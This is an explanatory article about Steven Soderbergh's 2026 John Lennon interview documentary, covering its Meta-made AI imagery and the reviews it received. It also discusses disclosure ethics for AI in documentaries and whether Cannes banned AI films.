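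Lennon and Ono gave the interview to promote *Double Fantasy*, his first album in five years. Laurie Kaye, Dave Sholin and Ron Hummel of the San Francisco radio station KFRC came with Bert Keane, a record company executive. They had been told not to ask about the Beatles, but according to Screen Daily (2026), Lennon brought up the band with little prompting. He also described an ordinary day at home, starting with coffee at 6 a.m. NME's *Steven Soderbergh wants to give you one last moment with John Lennon* (2026) reports that he refused to give his young son Sean sugary cereals.

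The couple were just as open about their marriage. Ono had thrown Lennon out in 1973, and The Film Stage reports that he called the months of freedom that followed the most miserable of his life. Ono said the sexual revolution of the 1960s had been for men only.

Outside the building, a stranger pestered Kaye with questions about Lennon, whom he shot that night. Soderbergh told NME that Kaye had thought of going back to warn the building's security staff but didn't, and has never forgiven herself. The film leaves this story until the end and never names the killer.

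Soderbergh and his editor, Nancy Main, edited about 165 minutes of tape and added more than 1,000 photographs and clips and 64 musical excerpts. According to TheWrap, a new photo appears with every line, and sometimes with every phrase. Kaye, Sholin and Hummel also recall the day on camera. Keane died while the film was in production.

### How new is the recording?

According to the Festival de Cannes page, the film presents the complete interview for the first time. The synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews, calls the interview "nearly complete". The first claim can't be right and the second is hardly more accurate, because a 97-minute film could hold at most 59% of the tape, even without any songs or new interviews.

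Reports differ on how much of the conversation was already public. NME reports that a radio special used an edited version after Lennon's death, but that nobody had heard most of the material. The Film Verdict's critic says that books, articles and documentaries have drawn on the interview for decades, and that the full version is on social media. The A.V. Club, which found Ono's contribution the freshest part, says the Beatles' *Anthology* documentary used much of the interview. NME may have been counting only official releases, in which case the accounts don't really conflict.

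POV Magazine's *Lennon's Last Interview* (2020) reports that the couple had also talked to the BBC's Andy Peebles for two hours on 6 December. KFRC's was therefore not their only radio interview about the album, although TheWrap describes it that way.

If Lennon's fans can already find the conversation online, they have less reason to see the film just for the audio. The pictures therefore matter more, especially the family photographs, hundreds of which Variety's critic had never seen before.

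### How Meta came to be involved

According to NME, the producer Nancy Saslow persuaded Kaye and her colleagues to give her the rights to the tape, then brought in Soderbergh. The Playlist's *'John Lennon, The Last Interview' Review* (2026) reports instead that Ono and Sean Lennon approached him. Saslow seems more likely to have been involved first, since Soderbergh said he didn't think Sean had ever heard the recording.

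By April 2025 the film was in production, and Soderbergh expected to finish it that year, according to Deadline's *Steven Soderbergh Shopping Documentary On Final Interview Of John Lennon* (2025). He was already looking for a distributor. In November the film still had no title. CFJC Today's *Steven Soderbergh Documentary To Focus On John Lennon's Final Interview* (2025) quotes him as saying that he did not want to reinvent the documentary and hoped as many people as possible would hear the conversation.

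Soderbergh told Deadline, in an interview quoted by The Independent, that the film-makers had laid out the conversation in chapters and found archive pictures wherever Lennon or Ono mentioned a particular person, event or piece of music. That left gaps where the couple talked about philosophy. Soderbergh put off dealing with these for as long as he could. His team then started experimenting with AI, but the money began to run out as they worked, and Meta offered to finish the film.

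Soderbergh has often mentioned the lack of money when defending the film, but that mainly explains why he worked with Meta. He was already trying AI when the offer came.

Meta gave Soderbergh tools it had not yet released to the public, and he had the results altered to his specifications. Meta's software made only some of the film's artificial imagery. The Film Verdict also credits Carolyn Carmines as creative director and BigStar Motion Design for motion graphics.

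### What the AI passages show

The circles of light and the rose are among the more abstract images. In one split-screen sequence, lovers caress on one side while paint mixes on the other. Elsewhere, babies in 1960s clothes cry. Muscular cavemen in leopard print flex and wink at the camera while Lennon and Ono discuss his macho behaviour. When Napoleon comes up, he appears on screen.

The A.V. Club's critic also saw people walking on water, and others floating through a sky that turns out to be the view through a window in the back of a head. The Playlist's critic found the children in military-style gear unsettling, though he could see why a director might not want to stage that with real children.

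Soderbergh calls all this "thematic surrealism". None of it is a deepfake of Lennon, and even hostile critics accept that. In a review excerpted on Metacritic (2026), the Telegraph's critic thanks God that Soderbergh resisted the temptation to resurrect Lennon.

Two critics thought the film also used AI on archive photographs. Max Borg wrote in Next Best Picture (2026) that Soderbergh used it to make some of the stills move a little. The A.V. Club's critic thought AI had stretched old photographs to recreate the moment when Lennon, at the London exhibition where he met Ono, climbed a ladder and found the word "Yes" on the ceiling.

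If Borg and The A.V. Club are right, Soderbergh used AI outside the dreamlike passages, and his figure of 10% may be too low. But designers have used ordinary software to animate still photographs for decades, and a motion graphics company worked on this film. Neither critic explains how he distinguished AI from that kind of animation. A shot-by-shot list from Soderbergh would settle the question.

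### Did Meta give money as well as tools?

Nobody has published the contract or the budget. Creative Bloq's *New John Lennon documentary will be a controversial test for AI video* took Soderbergh's account of Meta's offer to mean that he got the tools for free. The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta's AI in his Lennon documentary* reported that Meta also provided funding, but gave no source. AceShowbiz also mentions funding in an article based on the Deadline interview, but the parts of that interview that The Independent quoted don't mention payment.

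Borg reports that the film's credits name Meta as a production company, but neither The Film Verdict nor the festival's page lists it as one. The A.V. Club's critic suggested that Meta had paid Soderbergh "a ton of money", but was guessing at a motive.

Meta certainly supplied tools and probably some of the labour. It may also have paid cash, though this is unproven. Even without a payment, the help was worth money to Soderbergh, who was running out of funds with gaps still in his film and couldn't have paid to fill them.

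### The row before the festival

The argument started in April, weeks before the film screened at Cannes. Soderbergh told *Filmmaker* magazine about the AI imagery and said he planned to use "a lot of AI" in his next film, set during the Spanish-American War, as PetaPixel's *Steven Soderbergh Confirms Use of AI Images* reports. By 12 April he was saying the reaction surprised him, according to Netflix Junkie's *Steven Soderbergh Is "Mystified" by the Backlash* (2026). He later said he had expected it. Kotaku quotes him telling *Variety* that he is only scared of things he doesn't understand, and so had "felt obligated to engage" with AI.

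Many people seem to have expected the film to feature an artificial Lennon. MusicRadar's *I asked Sean and he said, 'Oh, he would've wanted to engage'* quotes Soderbergh complaining that they had jumped to the worst conclusion, that he would try to bring Lennon back to life. No Film School's *Did Steven Soderbergh Cross a Line Using AI* questioned the ethics of creating documentary footage of real people, even if they only sit and talk. The question was reasonable before the premiere, but the finished film has no such footage.

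The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh thinks John Lennon would have liked AI* made two objections that still applied after the premiere. First, the Beatles themselves had worked out how to illustrate abstract ideas without AI about fifty years earlier. Second, Sean Lennon had told Soderbergh that his father loved new technology and would have wanted to play with it, but Sean was five when his father died and can hardly have discussed the subject with him. Soderbergh conceded that nobody will ever know what Lennon would ultimately have thought of AI.

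The same article mentions the best precedent for Soderbergh's use of AI. In 2023 Paul McCartney used AI to clean up Lennon's voice on an old demo, and the result became the Beatles single "Now and Then". But that software recovered something Lennon had recorded, while he had no part in creating the cavemen in Soderbergh's film.

### Mixed reviews, for different reasons

The Associated Press reported that critics had overwhelmingly slammed the AI parts. They were kinder to the film as a whole. Metacritic gave it 53 out of 100, based on four reviews it classed as favourable, seven as mixed and none as negative. On Rotten Tomatoes, 56% of 18 reviews were favourable. The Hollywood Reporter found the film powerful and immersive, while The Guardian and The Telegraph each gave it the equivalent of 40 out of 100.

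The critics who disliked the AI had three complaints, and many reviews didn't separate them. Some thought the images were bad, and some thought they didn't suit an intimate conversation. A few thought Soderbergh should not have used AI at all, even if the images had been better.

#### Bad images

Screen Daily complained of "egregious AI-created visual ugliness", calling the cavemen grotesquely kitsch and the footage of Napoleon clumsily literal. Zilko described the imagery as appallingly ugly in *Steven Soderbergh's 'John Lennon*. Peter Bradshaw called the film a "bland AI clipshow" in The Guardian (2026). Micropsia (2026), a film site, objected that the images seemed to illustrate directly whatever Lennon had just said or sung.

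The software may well be to blame for the waxy figures that bothered The A.V. Club, and a newer model might do better. The literalness of the images is a separate fault. Somebody decided to illustrate a mention of Napoleon with a picture of Napoleon, and an animator given that instruction would have drawn one too.

Critics also disagreed about how much worse the AI looked than the film's ordinary animation. Micropsia preferred the animation and wanted more of it. The Playlist's critic found the two largely indistinguishable, except for the cavemen and the children in military gear.

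The AI-generated cavemen hurt the film's reception most. The Film Stage's critic thought the criticism of the AI was "both accurate and overwrought" and could tolerate the trippy flowers, but said the cavemen looked as if they were in a perfume advert. Soderbergh meant them to be funny, and Happy Mag reports that he also thought nobody could film such scenes authentically. The Playlist's critic understood the joke. Better software would probably have made the cavemen more realistic without winning over those who didn't.

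#### Images that don't suit the conversation

Christina Yang (2026), in The Upcoming, wrote that the AI sequences distract from the intimacy of the recording and surround it with a "strangely synthetic texture". NME's critic, in a review excerpted on Metacritic, complained that crying babies and streets flooded with oil are "a world away" from the film's tender central story. IndieWire's critic would have preferred to hear the interview as an audio programme.

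This complaint would apply equally if someone had painted the babies by hand. Several critics disliked decoration that may not have involved AI. Screen Daily thought the photographs often suffered from unnecessary watercolour effects and flashes of light, and The A.V. Club disliked the colour overlays and floating particles on the archive footage.

Megan Hilborne (2026), in The People's Movies, thought that the archive pictures alone would have been more than enough. She may be right, since a photograph of Lennon and Ono at home suits a remark about love at least as well as an image of a caveman. But TheWrap's critic, who liked the film, already found the barrage of images almost exhausting. Ten more minutes of photographs could have made that worse, unless Soderbergh had kept some of them on screen longer.

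#### Objections to any use of AI

The A.V. Club's review was the harshest. Its critic thought the film showed a way forward that "erases an army of collaborators" and called the film an AI sales pitch disguised as a documentary. The second criticism is about Meta, whose sponsorship of the festival made the apparent sales pitch look worse.

Borg also thought that Meta's credit blurred the line between a film and an advert, but he doesn't object to AI in itself. He praised *Social Landscapes*, a Swiss documentary that uses AI visuals to show the gap between real places and how people see them through social media, and argued that the artificial look served a purpose there. The Film Verdict's critic called Soderbergh's sequences a distraction at best, but thought the Beatles might well have embraced AI if they were active today. Few of the reviewers rejected the technology outright, although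 the most widely shared quotations can give that impression.

Variety's critic offered the most direct defence of the images, writing that no one would care if Soderbergh had made them with older technology, "and no one should care now". (The Next Web reported that Variety considered the AI sections the weakest part of the film, but omitted this defence.) This is a fair reply to anyone who would have admired the same flowers had an animator drawn them. But it doesn't answer Screen Daily, which would presumably have found the cavemen kitsch however they were made, or The A.V. Club, whose critic cares about the method because of the people it leaves out.

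### The film's defenders and Lennon's family

TheWrap's critic compared the AI sequences to the animated surrealism of *Yellow Submarine*, the Beatles' 1968 film, and said nothing in them was meant to pass for real. The Playlist gave the film an A-minus and said the AI was too brief to "poison the movie". In Rolling Stone Italia, Giulio Zoppello called the film "un'esperienza travolgente" (an overwhelming experience).

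Soderbergh told NME that Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, who is 93, and their son Sean gave him access to their archive and asked for no creative input. He watched the film with Sean in New York and said that Sean "seemed very pleased" and felt it represented his parents and their relationship accurately.

At the premiere, Thierry Frémaux read out a message from Sean. Hilborne, who was there, remembered it as praise for a beautiful film. The A.V. Club's critic noted another part, in which Sean called turning a single interview into a feature a bold move with plenty of pitfalls. Neither mentions any comment in the message about AI. Sean's approval is good evidence that the film treats his parents fairly, but much weaker evidence that he liked the cavemen. None of the reviews quotes Ono's opinion of the finished film.

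Soderbergh stayed in his seat while Frémaux introduced him. Hilborne put this down to shyness, while The A.V. Club's critic wondered about jet lag or embarrassment. Embarrassment seems unlikely, because Soderbergh spent the following days discussing the AI with reporters, including one from Vanity Fair who asked why he was content to be a spokesperson for it.

### Still waiting for a distributor

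The film was for sale at Cannes. Beatles Radio (2026) reported that the company 193, which the producer Patrick Wachsberger founded with backing from Legendary, had launched sales. Screen Daily listed the agency CAA as the seller for the United States. On 17 May Hallels (2026) reported that the film had no release date beyond the premiere, and The Next Web confirmed that it had no distributor. There has been no sign since of a buyer, a release date or a new version without the AI passages.

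Later reviews did not change the film's overall reception much. Peter Howell of the *Toronto Star* found it unexpectedly uplifting in late May. Borg gave it four out of ten on 1 June and suggested waiting for it to stream, so that viewers can listen to the interview and look away from the screen.

Rotten Tomatoes has no audience ratings for the film, so it isn't yet clear whether the public minds the AI as much as the critics did. Soderbergh wanted as many people as possible to hear what Lennon and Ono said that afternoon, but copies of the interview on social media have probably reached more people than his film has so far.

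## Soderbergh's two tests: necessity and disclosure

Soderbergh defended the AI in his Lennon documentary by arguing that a film-maker should use AI only where it is necessary and should then tell people about it. He explained these two rules in several interviews between April and late May 2026.

### What he told his interviewers

In the Associated Press interview *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in documentary about John Lennon at Cannes*, Soderbergh split the necessity test into two questions, whether AI is "the only way to accomplish what I want to see" and whether it is "truly the best way to do it". He expected many people to fail both. In ArtReview, before the festival, he thought anybody considering AI should ask whether it is necessary and whether it is better.

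On disclosure, Soderbergh told the Associated Press that people often find out "by accident, by some whistle blower" that someone has used AI to manipulate them. He called himself "my own whistle blower". He was talking about the world outside the arts, though The Next Web summarised his remarks as a complaint that everyone else in film is hiding their AI. He wants film-makers to be open too. Netflix Junkie quotes him telling Vanity Fair that openness might show "what the best use of it is", a phrase he preferred to "guardrails".

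He also thinks a respected director should go much further than he has. He said nobody with enough creative credibility had yet gone "full-metal AI", and that people can't know where the line is until somebody crosses it. He didn't think he had crossed it. Darren Aronofsky's studio had arguably gone that far already with its wholly AI-made shorts, though Soderbergh may have had a feature in mind.

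An experiment like that would show what audiences will tolerate, but not whether the film was fair to the people whose work trained the software, because audiences don't know who those people are. It is also hard to reconcile with the necessity test, since a director who uses AI throughout a film to see how people react has chosen the tool before finding a need for it.

Vanity Fair also raised the resistance of other film-makers, including Soderbergh's friend Guillermo del Toro. Soderbergh had addressed this in April without naming anyone, when he told Variety, as quoted by Kotaku, that some people he loves and respects refuse to engage with AI and that this is "their privilege." MusicRadar reports that he calls himself "pro-choice." His position is courteous, but it doesn't answer del Toro's worry that many individual choices about AI can together leave beginners with nothing to learn on.

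### "Only way" and "best way"

Film-makers can create almost any image in more than one way, so a director who took "only way" literally would hardly ever use AI. "Best way" would let her use it far more often, because she would only have to prefer the AI result.

If AI is the only way to get an image, it is also the best way. Requiring a director to meet both standards is therefore the same as requiring "only way", and letting her meet either one is the same as requiring "best way". The ArtReview wording works better as a pair if "better" means that the film is better with the image than without it. A director would then ask whether she can get the image by other means and whether she needs it at all.

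Her answer still depends on how narrowly she describes what she wants. If Soderbergh wanted something on screen while Lennon talked about love, he had dozens of options. If he wanted exactly what Meta's software produced, he had to use that software, but by that reasoning every use of AI is necessary. She has to base the description on the purpose of the scene, before anyone has seen what the software makes.

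A project by Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, is a good test of the rule. Strange (2026), in *Alex Gibney's Elon Musk Film Has a Wild New Star*, quotes him as saying that no Black actors wanted to appear in a film of his with no good Black characters. The project "sort of died" until AI let him make the characters without the actors. By the "only way" standard, Schrader has a stronger case than Soderbergh because the actors had turned him down. But they objected to the script, and AI let him ignore their objection, so a director can pass the necessity test without asking whether he ought to have the image.

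### Does a lack of money make AI necessary?

Soderbergh told ArtReview that he couldn't have finished the film without the AI tools. "That's what I mean by necessity", he said. He had earlier told Variety that ten years ago he would have needed an effects company "at an unbelievable cost", according to Netflix Junkie. So another method existed, but he couldn't afford it.

A film-maker's budget should have some bearing on whether AI counts as necessary. If it had none, a studio could obey the rule by paying for animation, while a student who couldn't afford it would have to drop the scene. But if any shortage of money were enough, a producer could make AI count as necessary by budgeting nothing for animators.

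Soderbergh was short of money for the philosophical passages partly because he left them until last. If he had started with those ten minutes, he might have run out of money on something that a photograph could cover.

Soderbergh could also have finished the film without AI. He told ArtReview that he could have found archive material for these passages but thought it "really suboptimal". That is a reason to prefer AI as the "best way" to make them. Meta's offer makes necessity harder to judge, because Soderbergh needed help and Meta's help came with its software. Cash from a foundation could have paid for animators, though there is no sign that any foundation offered it.

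Documentary-makers have filled gaps like this for decades. Derek Jarman's *Blue* (1993) shows an unchanging blue screen for 79 minutes while voices describe his illness and his failing sight. *I Met the Walrus* (2007) uses a recording of Lennon himself, made in 1969 when Jerry Levitan, a 14-year-old Canadian, got into his Toronto hotel room with a tape recorder. The film sets about five minutes of the tape to animated drawings that illustrate Lennon's words almost as fast as he says them. It was nominated for an Oscar, but it has only about half as much animation as Soderbergh needed.

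### The Lennon passages under each standard

Soderbergh's strongest example is the sequence of crying babies in 1960s clothes. MusicRadar quotes him telling Deadline, "You can't shoot that." He added that if someone did film a crowd of one-year-olds crying in tie-dye, it wouldn't be funny once people knew it was real. He is probably right about filming babies, but nobody would have that concern if the babies were drawn.

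| Passage | Was AI the only way? | Was AI the best way? |
|---|---|---|
| Circles of light and the rose | No, animators could have made them | Plausibly, since he couldn't describe what he wanted and needed quick drafts to react to |
| Crying babies | No, but the alternatives were drawings or computer graphics | Arguable, if the joke needs babies that look nearly real |
| Cavemen | No, actors in costume could have played them | Probably not, since the joke fell flat with many critics |
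| Napoleon | No, there are plenty of paintings of him | No |

A strict reading of the necessity test therefore rules out all four. If "only way" means the only way he could afford, the rose and the babies pass, as long as we accept that the film needed pictures of that kind. If the test is "best way", the rose has a fair claim to pass, the babies have a weaker one, and the other two have very little.

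Soderbergh has no such doubts. He spoke of a "moral obligation" to make the best version of the film, according to ABC Audio's *Director Steven Soderbergh talks using AI in new John Lennon documentary* (2026), and said he knew the tools had produced that version. But he never made other versions to compare it with. The critics had no other versions to compare either, so their dislike of the cavemen doesn't prove that drawings would have worked.

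*9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, a partly joking column by anlen and Cizek (2026), warns against AI dream sequences because they always end up as "the same vaguely ethereal AI slop". The column doesn't name its targets. Still, if AI keeps giving directors much the same dream sequences, it is an odd choice for illustrating two people as distinctive as Lennon and Ono.

*Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) is a convincing case for using AI. Its director, David France, filmed gay and lesbian people in danger from the Chechen authorities and used machine learning to replace their faces with those of American activists, as Castillo describes in The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest*. AI wasn't strictly the only way to protect them, since he could have blurred their faces, but blurring would have hidden their expressions as they described traumatic experiences.

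### What openness does and doesn't answer

If Soderbergh tells viewers about the AI, they can't complain that he deceived them, but most of his critics had other complaints. An honest interview doesn't comfort an animator who loses a job to software, and the reviewers who called the cavemen ugly already knew how Soderbergh had made them. Schrader was also very open about AI. The column by anlen and Cizek lists transparency among the questions to ask about an AI documentary, along with consent, purpose, training data and environmental cost.

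Openness does help indirectly with the complaints about jobs and training, because unions can't bargain over AI use, and photographers can't object to the use of their pictures, if they don't know about it. Soderbergh promised "total transparency" about how he works, but he can only disclose what he knows. Unless Meta told him what its software was trained on, he can't answer the question photographers care about most.

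### What to disclose, to whom and when

The most detailed answer comes from the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary producers who find and check historical footage. They began meeting in 2023, after seeing AI-generated pictures pass for old photographs. *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, a French translation of the group's guidelines, separates openness towards colleagues from openness towards the audience.

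Colleagues include lawyers, insurers, distributors and the people in the film. For them the Alliance recommends a cue sheet, like the ones productions keep for music. It should list every AI element with these details:

- the prompt, the date, and the version and terms of the software
- any reference picture or recording, and who holds the copyright
- a description of the element and the time at which it appears

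The Alliance also suggests a temporary watermark on AI material during editing, so that nobody mistakes it for the real thing.

For audiences, the Alliance suggests captions, a distinctive frame around the AI images, or a narrator who mentions them. A notice at the start or end is not enough by itself, because people cut clips out of documentaries and viewers miss the credits. It also wants film-makers to mention AI in trailers and press releases, and to credit the tool, the company and whoever wrote the prompts.

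Soderbergh did well on timing, since he talked about the AI in April, weeks before anyone could see the film. He named the company, said AI made up about 10% of the film, explained its purpose and even described some prompts. Someone who comes across a clip of the cavemen in 2030 won't have read those interviews, but can probably tell from the look of the images that they are AI-generated. He has been less open about his deal with Meta than about the images. Viewers might reasonably want to know what Meta's help was worth, because that affects how they judge his praise for its tools.

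Other directors have told the public less. According to Strange, Danny Boyle said that his film *Ink* has about 30 seconds of AI, used to animate a couple of old photographs. He didn't name the tool. Ben Affleck said that he used AI "for lots of things" on *Animals* but wouldn't say what, according to *'Animals': Ben Affleck Says He Used AI "For Lots Of Things"* (Booth, 2026). He called it a good example because *Animals* is "a very human movie", but nobody can check that claim without knowing what the AI did.

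Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the company had used generative AI in 300 projects, as Singh notes in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*. Viewers can't tell from that total whether the film they are watching is one of them.

The most useful fact a director can disclose is why they used AI. Viewers also need to know which images involve it. The number of minutes of AI footage is easy to report but can mislead badly, because a few seconds of a faked recording can do more harm than ten minutes of dancing flowers.

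### Do critics punish honesty?

Soderbergh took months of abuse for using AI, which he could have kept fairly quiet. David Fincher, who gave details of the AI alterations in his film *Cliff Booth*, has also had to defend them, as The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026) reports. Other directors might well decide not to disclose their own use of AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a director who admits to using AI suffers 10 points of damage to her reputation, and one who is caught later suffers 30. If the chance of being caught is one in five, staying silent does her 6 points of damage on average (0.2 × 30), so she keeps quiet. Admitting it does less damage only when the chance of being caught rises above one in three. If critics did only 5 points of damage to directors who admit it, that threshold would fall to one in six.

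Critics could therefore encourage honesty by criticising the concealment of AI more harshly than its use. They shouldn't have to pretend to like the cavemen, though, because praising bad images to reward the director's candour would also mislead readers. And it isn't all that clear that candour is penalised, because Soderbergh's openness also brought him far more attention than a documentary built on an old radio interview would normally get.

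Raising the chance of exposure would probably work better, and film insurers and distributors can do this. Squire (2025), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, explains that records of AI use help a production get errors and omissions insurance, which covers legal claims against a film. Distributors care too, because copyright may not protect some AI-generated material. If a producer has to hand over a cue sheet to sell her film, disclosure no longer depends on her courage. PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, written by the Alliance's directors, suggests a similar approach in which funders, broadcasters and festivals build the principles into their own requirements.

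### The voice in *Roadrunner*

Unlike people watching a thriller, who expect invention, people watching a documentary expect the record to be real. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) explains that documentaries also build on earlier ones, so a fake in one can turn up in the next as history. The Alliance argued in a 2023 open letter that mixing real and unreal material "taints all of it".

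The best-known dispute predates today's video generators. Morgan Neville's *Roadrunner* (2021) is about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died by suicide in 2018. Neville wanted to hear Bourdain speak a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded, so he had a software company copy Bourdain's voice from hours of existing tape. In one line, from an email to a friend, Bourdain asks whether the friend is happy.

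The film didn't tell viewers that the voice was artificial. Neville disclosed it when a writer for *The New Yorker* asked how he had got a recording of the email, and he said viewers wouldn't be able to identify the other artificial lines. He also said he had consulted people close to Bourdain, but Bourdain's former wife publicly denied approving it. When the Alliance was drafting its guidelines in 2024, techyes' *Documentarians are weighing the ethics of using AI to create synthetic voices* still used this voice as its example of a controversial use of AI.

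Neville's defence was that Bourdain really wrote the words. But viewers also hear whether a man sounds tired, bitter or amused, and in a film that tries to understand a suicide they will treat that tone, which the software supplied, as evidence of his state of mind. An actor could have read the same email without misleading anybody, because audiences know that convention.

The artificial lines add up to less than a minute, compared with nearly ten minutes of AI in the Lennon film. Soderbergh used the real voices of Lennon and Ono and invented pictures to go with them. Nobody has left his film with a false belief about how Lennon sounded, so mixing real and unreal material doesn't make a whole film untrustworthy as long as viewers can tell which is which.

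Consent also matters. For *On Top*, Haley Watson wanted her subject, Jaime, to read old diary entries in the voice they had before they transitioned and began taking hormones. Squire reports that Jaime recorded the entries and that software then recreated their earlier voice, keeping the inflections of the new reading. Jaime took part throughout, but Watson would still need to tell viewers that the voice was recreated, because they could otherwise take it for a recording from the time.

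A film-maker can't always get consent, and sometimes shouldn't have to. Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, which premiered at Venice in September, uses an AI copy of Elon Musk's voice to repeat things he really said, according to Strange. Musk called the film a hit piece. If critical documentaries needed their subjects' permission, nobody would make them. Without consent, disclosure is the only safeguard left, and an actor or plain text on the screen would have been safer than the AI voice.

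### Illustration and false evidence

A workable way to separate illustration from false evidence is to ask what a viewer would conclude about the past from the image. Soderbergh's rose is plainly illustration by that standard. The Alliance reserves its strongest warnings for cases where viewers would draw a conclusion about the past, such as making a real person say something they never said, altering footage of a real event, or generating a realistic historical scene that never happened.

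Netflix's true-crime film *What Jennifer Did* faced this problem in 2024. 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* accused it of adding fake pictures to the historical record, the same week the Alliance's founders presented their draft guidelines to other documentary-makers. One of the film's producers replied that the pictures of the woman were real and that only the background had been changed, to protect a source. Protecting a source is a good reason to alter a photograph, but viewers of a film about a murder will examine photographs for clues, so they need to know it was altered.

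Staged scenes have always carried some of this risk, but the Alliance rates AI as more dangerous than traditional re-creations because it takes so little time and money. Audiences have also had decades to learn what a re-enactment looks like. Stephanie Jenkins, one of the Alliance's founders, says in NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries* that generative AI has no such "cinematic language" yet, so she thinks film-makers have to be open about using it.

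Animated archive photographs fall between illustration and evidence. In *14th*, which reached Netflix on 4 December, Ava DuVernay used AI to animate archive pictures, many showing Black social clubs and school groups. She told *The Hollywood Reporter* that her team hadn't fabricated a person or put words in anyone's mouth, and that viewers felt closer to the period. Castillo replied in *The A.V. Club* that DuVernay could have staged the scenes with actors or left the photographs still.

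DuVernay's standard is looser than that of the Alliance, which asks film-makers to keep a source in its original form or warn the audience. A moving picture suggests that somebody filmed the scene. If software animates a school photograph so that a girl turns her head and smiles, a viewer may remember the software-made smile as hers.

The same standard applies to Soderbergh's film. If the two critics were right to suspect AI in its moving photographs, those few seconds needed a caption more than the scenes with cavemen did.

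## Did Cannes ban AI films? Eligibility rules and labels

In a report that Newsday carried during the festival, the Associated Press wrote that Cannes was "issuing no decrees banning AI from film selections — for now". The festival's published regulations support this. The Guardian and other outlets reported that Cannes had banned AI from competing for the Palme d'Or, but that claim seems to have come from a speech.

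### What Iris Knobloch said on 9 April

Knobloch, the festival's president, spoke about AI just before Frémaux announced the 2026 films in Paris. *Cannes 2026*, Scott Macaulay's article in *Film Comment*, quotes her most fully in English. She said the festival was defending everyone's freedom to create, "but only for human beings", and that a movie is "not just a patchwork of data, it's a personal vision".

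Brăteanu's *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography* summarised a Romanian broadcaster's account the same afternoon. In this version, she accepted that AI had already entered creative work but refused to let it dictate the industry's norms.

Other reports gave AI much less space. Screen Daily mentioned it once, alongside political unrest, as a reason why giving films a platform was no longer enough. *Festival de Cannes 2026* (2026), from the listings site Sortiraparis, mentions AI in brackets in a list of the opening themes. A journalist who had just heard the festival ban AI would be unlikely to report it that way. The festival has kept a video of the event online, on the page *On-demand* (2026), so anyone who reports a ban should be able to quote the sentence that announced it.

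Knobloch refused to let AI dictate its law to cinema. Brăteanu's headline reported this as a refusal to let AI influence cinema at all, which readers could easily have mistaken for a ban. Some accounts online went further and described a "Back to Basics" policy, under which the festival had barred generative AI from the Competition and cut back on American blockbusters. The claim about blockbusters is wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the rest of the story. Frémaux had spent part of a March interview explaining how cheaply the studios could come.

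Macaulay thought Knobloch was distinguishing between using AI tools and using AI to generate stories. He may be right, since Frémaux announced Soderbergh's Lennon film minutes later. But Knobloch doesn't make that distinction in the words Macaulay quotes, and "only for human beings" could apply to pictures as easily as to stories.

### What the regulations contain

None of the fourteen articles in Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Official Selection feature films* mentions AI. A feature must be less than a year old and must not have appeared online, at another international festival or in cinemas outside its home country. It must also serve the festival's aim of showcasing "high-quality works" and contributing to the evolution of cinema. The rules for shorts, *Short films In Competition*, add a 15-minute limit and don't mention AI either.

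Films in the Competition have to meet one extra condition, a release in French cinemas. The festival announced it in a press release after French cinema owners objected to two Netflix films in the 2017 Competition. The condition applied from 2018, and Netflix stayed away that year. If Cannes had made a similar exclusion for AI in the Competition, the obvious place for it would have been beside this condition.

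The feature regulations date from November 2025, so they couldn't have included any rule that Knobloch introduced in April. But the festival's *Submit a film* page, updated after her speech, still listed the 2026 conditions without any reference to AI. A new rule would also have come too late in the selection process. Producers had to register their films by 13 March and deliver them by 23 March. When Knobloch spoke, 17 days after the delivery deadline, Frémaux had already chosen 21 films for the Competition.

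Frémaux doesn't need a rule to keep AI out, however. Article 2 gives the festival "sole discretion" over what it shows, and Article 13 lets it settle any case that the regulations didn't foresee. He could reject every film that contains a generated image without explaining why. TheWrap saw no AI in the Competition, and Soderbergh's documentary was shown outside it. An unwritten policy against AI could explain both facts, but it may also be that few good films used AI visibly and that Cannes put the documentary outside the Competition because it usually puts documentaries there.

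So Knobloch made a statement of values. The festival may have a private selection policy, but there is no evidence of one. The detailed accounts of a ban are unproved without a festival document to support them.

Two existing clauses could still affect a film made with AI. Producers guarantee that they made the film with respect for the "integrity and dignity" of everyone who contributed to it. If a producer copied an actor's face without permission, the actor could try to use that clause. Producers also guarantee that they have the rights needed to screen the film.

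But suppose an illustrator complains that the generated images in a selected film copy her work. Under Article 5, the festival can't judge her complaint, and it can't withdraw the film because of it without an enforceable decision from a French court. She is unlikely to get one during the twelve-day festival. The festival may withdraw a film in an "exceptional event", but the regulations don't define the phrase, and an ordinary copyright dispute would probably not qualify.

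### What Thierry Frémaux said

Frémaux sounded relaxed about AI in March. In the *Variety* interview *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval*, Keslassy (2026) asked him whether it worried him. He replied that "it will become normalized and integrated just like other technologies before it", and that film-makers had long relied on technology that foreshadowed it. He also expressed solidarity with screenwriters and actors, who he said were "rightly concerned about the misuse of AI". The word "misuse" suggests he thinks AI also has proper uses.

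In May he suggested that films might carry labels saying they are free of AI, much as winemakers label some wines organic. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper that reported the idea, called his remarks before the opening one of the strongest warnings yet from a major festival figure. He told reporters that the festival was on the side of artists, screenwriters, actors and voice actors. "It requires legislation," he said, according to Newsday. "We need to control this."

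His tone was firmer in May, but he hadn't changed his mind. People can expect a technology to become normal and still want laws about it, as they did with cars. The label depends on AI becoming normal, just as nobody needed to call wine organic until most growers were using synthetic chemicals. It would also be an odd proposal if Cannes had already banned AI from the Competition, because audiences would then know that any film selected for it was free of AI.

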